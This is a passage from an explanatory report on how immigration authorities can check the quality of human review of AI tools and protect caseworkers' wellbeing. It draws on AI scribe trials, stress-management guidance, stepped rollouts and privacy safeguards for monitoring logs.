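| What managers see | What they hope it means | What else it could mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More overrides | Officials correct more errors | They change unimportant details to reach a target | Count how many overrides corrected an error |
| More planted errors caught | Officials check more carefully | They recognise the planted cases | Use new cases and look for missed errors in a random sample |
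| Longer review times | Officials read more | They leave files open | Compare time with errors caught |
| Fewer successful appeals | Refusals have become sounder | Fewer applicants can find a lawyer | Ask a panel to review randomly chosen refusals |

Managers have reasons to improve the figures. Tuckett describes an expectation that no more than 15% of British asylum interviews should need a follow-up, although the Home Office denies that this was a target. Some offices banned one type of follow-up interview, and some encouraged caseworkers to write to applicants instead. A low number of follow-ups in these offices would not show that the first interviews had been thorough. An internal Home Office team also raised its rating of the asylum offices' quality checks from "limited" to "moderate" without considering their quality scores, which were below the accepted level. The change may have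 been justified on other grounds, but someone outside the team should look at the evidence when a rating improves despite poor results.

An authority can make manipulation harder by deciding in advance how it will choose cases, how many it will check and what error rate it will tolerate. The ICO recommends documenting all three and keeping a log of overrides with reasons. Staff also need to be able to object without harming their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this a condition of effective oversight where managers measure how many cases staff complete.

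## Monitoring and protecting staff wellbeing

Reviewers may catch every error planted to test them only by working through lunch and taking files home. An authority that measures accuracy alone will not notice the strain until they fall ill or resign. To find out whether a tool helps or harms staff, the authority has to survey them before and after introducing it and compare the results with those of colleagues who do not have it yet.

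### Colleagues without the tool

The best examples of such comparisons come from medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. For *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians at six American health systems before they started using a scribe and again after 30 days. HealthDay reports that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% among the 263 clinicians analysed. In a similar study, described in UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*, the share fell from 51% to 29% among participating physicians.

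The scribes may have contributed little to these falls. Olson and colleagues studied volunteers, who probably expected the tool to help. People also tend to volunteer for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway, though it is impossible to tell how many without a comparison group.

Randomised trials address this problem. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to usual care, with groups balanced for burnout at the start. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, one scribe cut documentation time by nearly 10% compared with usual care, and both showed "potential benefits" for burnout. This is a much more cautious claim than a fall from 51% to 29%.

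*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial at the University of Wisconsin, in which everyone eventually got the AI scribe, but in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians were less exhausted with the scribe and spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less on documentation each day. Their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The software company funded none of the research, but the hospital that used the scribe funded some of it.

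Doctors are only comparable workers. A scribe mainly takes over typing, whereas an asylum summary or a dialect percentage can also change the decision, so officials may not feel the same relief. But an immigration authority could copy the design:

| Offices | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| C and D | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
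| E and F | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

The authority should draw lots to decide the order in which offices get the tool, because managers would otherwise start with the keenest or best-staffed ones. Suppose offices A and B get it first, and their average exhaustion score falls from 56 to 50 in the spring. In the four offices still waiting, the score falls from 55 to 52, perhaps because everyone has had a pay rise. The tool then accounts for about three of the six points. The authority also has to keep targets unchanged until every office has the tool, or the comparison will show the combined effect of the tool and the new targets.

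Colleagues who share a manager and a caseload tend to give similar answers, so a survey of a few large offices contains less information than it seems to. If each office has *m* people and the correlation between colleagues' answers is *ρ*, a simple comparison of offices is worth only as many independent answers as

total number of people / (1 + (*m* − 1) *ρ*)

With six offices of 40 people and a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same office, 240 answers give about as much information as 81 independent ones. A staggered rollout recovers some of the lost information because researchers can also compare each office with its own earlier scores. Adding offices still helps more than adding people in the same offices.

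The Home Office has missed its chance to do this for its two asylum tools, but could still do so for its letter-writing assistant if it has not yet introduced it.

### What to track and how often

Choosing good measures is difficult even where everyone agrees that the work is harmful. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) concerns people who look at violent or abusive material for technology companies, much as police investigators do. It concludes that researchers struggle to measure these workers' mental health well enough to evaluate improvements in the workplace. An authority should therefore use several measures, for example on this schedule:

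| What to track | How often | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion, perceived workload, moral distress and control over decisions | Monthly | The same five or six questions each time |
| Burnout and trauma symptoms | Before the tool, then every six months | Full questionnaires |
| Moral injury | Before the tool, then yearly | Moral Injury Outcome Scale and confidential interviews |
| Sickness absence | Monthly | Totals for each office |
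| Resignations | Monthly | Totals, exit interviews and a survey six months after leaving |

These intervals are a compromise between noticing changes quickly and not asking too much of staff. The two questionnaires that the American immigration judges answered have 36 questions in total, and few people would fill them in every month. A short survey could ask how often in the past month an official knew what a case needed but could not do it, and how often she felt free to depart from the tool's output. The answers would not diagnose anyone, but a sudden change in one office would give managers a reason to ask why.

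An annual survey is too infrequent to monitor how a new tool affects staff wellbeing. British caseworkers have typically left after about 11 months, so many would join and resign without answering one.

Absence figures also lag behind the problem, because people usually keep working for some time after they begin to feel ill. They may then give another reason for staying at home. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in *Tackling work-related stress using the Management Standards approach* (2017) that staff sometimes hide stress-related absence because of stigma. Low absence may just mean people are afraid to call in sick. EuroPris, an organisation of European prison services, suggests analysing absence trends every quarter and following up with support. The trends can show where a problem is, but only after it has made people ill.

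Resignations come later still, and they distort the survey results. Suppose 20 of an office's 100 caseworkers are severely exhausted, then 15 of them resign and 15 healthy recruits replace them. In the next survey, 5% of staff are severely exhausted instead of 20%, although nobody has recovered. If the survey is fully anonymous, the authority cannot tell from it that different people answered. An outside researcher could give each person a code, so that the authority learns how individuals' scores change without learning whose they are.

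The same researcher could contact people after they leave, when they no longer need a good reference. HSE recommends exit interviews to find out whether stress contributed to people leaving.

### What official guidance asks for

British employers have a legal duty to assess the risk of stress at work and act on it, according to HSE's *What are the Management Standards?*. The standards cover six areas: demands, control, support, relationships, role and change. Employers may use an equivalent method instead.

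A computer tool can affect several of these areas at once. An interview summary reduces the demands on a caseworker by giving her less to read. But if her manager questions every override, she loses control over her decisions, and she may no longer know whether her role is to judge the claim or to check the machine. HSE advises employers to consider the job as a whole, since changing one element at a time may just move the problem to another.

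HSE also offers a 35-question survey, which gives an average score for each area. The survey measures working conditions, so an authority would have to add questions about symptoms. HSE warns against relying on a survey alone, especially when few people reply, because one manager may encourage staff to answer while another discourages them. It suggests discussing the results with groups of employees, and has found that the problem with the worst score is not always the one that matters most to them.

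The European Union has guidance written specifically for asylum offices, the *Practical guide on the welfare of asylum and reception staff* (2021). EASO, the predecessor of today's EU asylum agency, began work on it with a 2019 survey of 89 people in 23 countries. Front-line officers said their main sources of stress were daily exposure to traumatic content, high workload and low pay, while managers complained more about bureaucracy, poorly structured work and insecure jobs. The evidence comes directly from the asylum field, but 89 people are too few to show how common each problem is.

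The guide, which is not legally binding, recommends that authorities survey wellbeing at the start, assess every employee's needs once a year and evaluate any support they introduce. Under its recommendations, candidates should know about the particular strains of the job before they accept it, and staff should be able to see a specialist during working hours.

Many of the guide's indicators count activities, such as the number of people who attended stress-management training. An authority could score well on these even if staff wellbeing declined. The guide's third part, from EUAA (2023), comes closer to measuring results because it includes one survey before a programme and another at the end. But an office that surveys only its own staff, without a comparison group, will have difficulty telling whether the programme caused any change, as the first studies of AI scribes did.

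### Supervision, peer support, rotation and debriefing

*Supervision* means that a trained person helps staff reflect on difficult cases. EUAA gives the example of a monthly session, with more on request, led by a social worker or an outside specialist. EASO also recommends "intervision", in which colleagues of equal rank work together on one person's problem. Prison services use similar methods, such as the reflective groups with outside support that EuroPris mentions in Slovakia. These recommendations draw on the experience of authorities and their experts, which is weaker evidence than a trial. An authority about to introduce supervision could stagger it across offices, as with a new tool.

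At least one large trial has tested peer support. The British navy introduced Trauma Risk Management, a programme some police forces also use, on six of twelve warships, chosen at random. Greenberg and colleagues reported in 2010 that it did no harm but made no significant difference to sailors' mental health or to the stigma of seeking help. The trial took place during a quiet period, so it provides little evidence of whether the programme helps crews or police officers who have just been through a traumatic event.

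The evidence on single-session debriefing, in which a counsellor asks people to go through a traumatic event in detail soon afterwards, is more discouraging. Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2002 and found that one session did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. In one trial, people who were debriefed were more likely to have the disorder a year later. The participants were mostly patients and victims of accidents or crime, but the result is still a good reason not to make debriefing compulsory for officials. A single session is also poorly suited to asylum work, because a caseworker's distress may build up over hundreds of interviews.

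Rotation reduces each person's exposure by spreading it among more people. A police force could move investigators away from abuse images for a few months each year, but their replacements would then see the images and would be slower to recognise a useful clue. In asylum offices, rotation can mean that the person deciding a claim has no memory of the interview to compare with the summary.

Caseload limits look more promising in theory because they address a cause of exhaustion, the shortage of time that the American immigration judges complained of. But where a tool shortens the paperwork, a limit on the number of cases may not be enough, because caseworkers could end up spending all the time saved on more interviews about torture or rape. An authority could also limit the hours per week that each caseworker spends on such interviews.

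### Removing the causes of moral injury

Resilience training may help an official sleep, but it does not correct a faulty summary or give her time to read the transcript. *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) makes a similar argument about people who deal with harmful content at technology companies. It argues that individual psychotherapy cannot effectively treat moral injury and that employers should change the systems that cause it. The paper is an opinion piece without new data, and it probably overstates the case against therapy, because someone who already feels lasting guilt may need therapy whatever her employer changes. But it is hard to dispute that employers should address the causes. Training can even add to the burden, as ethics training did for one interviewee in the Dutch study of soldiers and police.

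The four measures below address the causes described earlier. The case for them is theoretical, because none of the research covered here has tested whether they prevent moral injury in officials.

Staff first need a safe way to report a tool's errors. Colleen Taylor's department ignored her warnings about Robodebt, so an email address for reports is not enough. A caseworker should be able to flag a sentence in a summary from within the case file. The report should go to someone who does not set her targets, and that person should tell her the findings by a set deadline. If the fault affects other cases, the authority has to look for them. Otherwise, she will know that colleagues are still relying on the same error.

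Officials also need the authority to pause a case. If a caseworker doubts a dialect result, she could wait for a linguist to listen to the recording without the delay counting against her target. A senior colleague would review the pause after a few days, so that difficult files do not sit untouched for months. Pauses also harm applicants, especially those in detention, who should not stay locked up because an official doubts a computer's result. A police officer who doubts a face match on the street cannot pause the case for a week, so he should instead be allowed to let the person go without having to justify it afterwards.

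Feedback on outcomes is the most likely of the four to harm officials as well as help them. Officials can hardly improve their judgment if they never learn which decisions were wrong, but finding out may turn an ordinary refusal into a source of lasting guilt. An authority can at least avoid sending only bad news, since a caseworker who hears about every successful appeal and never about the decisions that judges upheld will get a false picture of her own work. If someone has died after a refusal, a manager should tell the caseworker in person, and explain what the tool showed her and how much time she had to decide.

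Finally, staff should know before a tool goes live who will answer for its mistakes. Suppose the tool's summary omits an arrest. If the caseworker did the checks her employer required, in the time it gave her, the employer should answer for the error. If she had the time and skipped the checks, her manager can treat it like any other lapse. If the targets made the checks impossible, the managers who set them should answer for it. This rule would keep the caseworker out of Elish's moral crumple zone without excusing carelessness. She might still feel guilty about the error, even if nobody blames her.

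### When monitoring becomes surveillance

EUAA says staff often mistake monitoring for a means of control, but staff may have good reason to see it that way. A log that records whether a caseworker opened the transcript also shows when she took a break, how fast she scrolls and that she worked more slowly in the week after a funeral. Managers who promise not to use this data against her can change their minds or leave.

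An authority still needs some logs to investigate mistakes and measure the quality of human review. It can decide in advance what each log is for, who may open it and when to delete it. Office-wide totals are usually enough for a wellbeing study. An investigator working on an appeal may need to see what one caseworker read on a particular day, but not her clicks for the rest of the year.

Health data need stricter protection. If an official thinks her burnout score could affect her promotion, she will report no symptoms, so weak protection harms the authority's evidence as well as her privacy. Occupational health staff or outside researchers should hold the individual answers and give managers only group results. HSE's suggestion that performance appraisals are an opportunity to explore whether someone is under excessive pressure is therefore questionable. Even if the manager is kind, an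 official whose pay depends on the appraisal has a strong reason to say she is fine. EASO's proposal to ask job applicants how they cope with stress has the same weakness.

Group results can also give people away. Suppose an office of 24 has an average exhaustion score of 50, and a separate table shows that the 20 people in its main team average 46. Anyone can then work out that the other four average 70:

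(24 × 50 − 20 × 46) / 4 = 70

Leaving a small team out of the table does not protect its members if readers can work out its figure by subtracting the other teams' figures from the office total. The researchers would have to merge the team of four with another team, or publish only the figure for the whole office.

### Faster decisions and fewer overrides

An office's speed and override rate can look excellent for opposite reasons. In this invented example, six months after getting a new version of a tool, caseworkers decide 20% more cases and override 5% of its recommendations, down from 8%. The table shows two situations that would produce these figures.

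| | Before | After, if the tool is better | After, if staff are exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Recommendations that are wrong | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations that staff catch | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Errors missed per 1,000 cases | 30 | 18 | 60 |
| Average exhaustion score (0–100) | 52 | 46 | 64 |

In the first situation, staff override the tool less because there is less to correct, and they have more energy left at the end of the day. In the second, the tool is no better than before, and tired caseworkers miss twice as many errors. Managers cannot use their two figures to distinguish these situations. An expert panel would find the missed errors by reviewing a random sample, and managers might see signs of the problem sooner in the monthly survey.

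The survey cannot replace the panel, because caseworkers who trust the tool too much may feel relaxed and score well on wellbeing while missing errors. If exhaustion rises and fewer errors are found, the authority could restore the old targets in a randomly chosen half of its teams and see whether both figures recover. It should compare figures by team, because linking a caseworker's exhaustion score to her missed errors would put her health data into her performance record.
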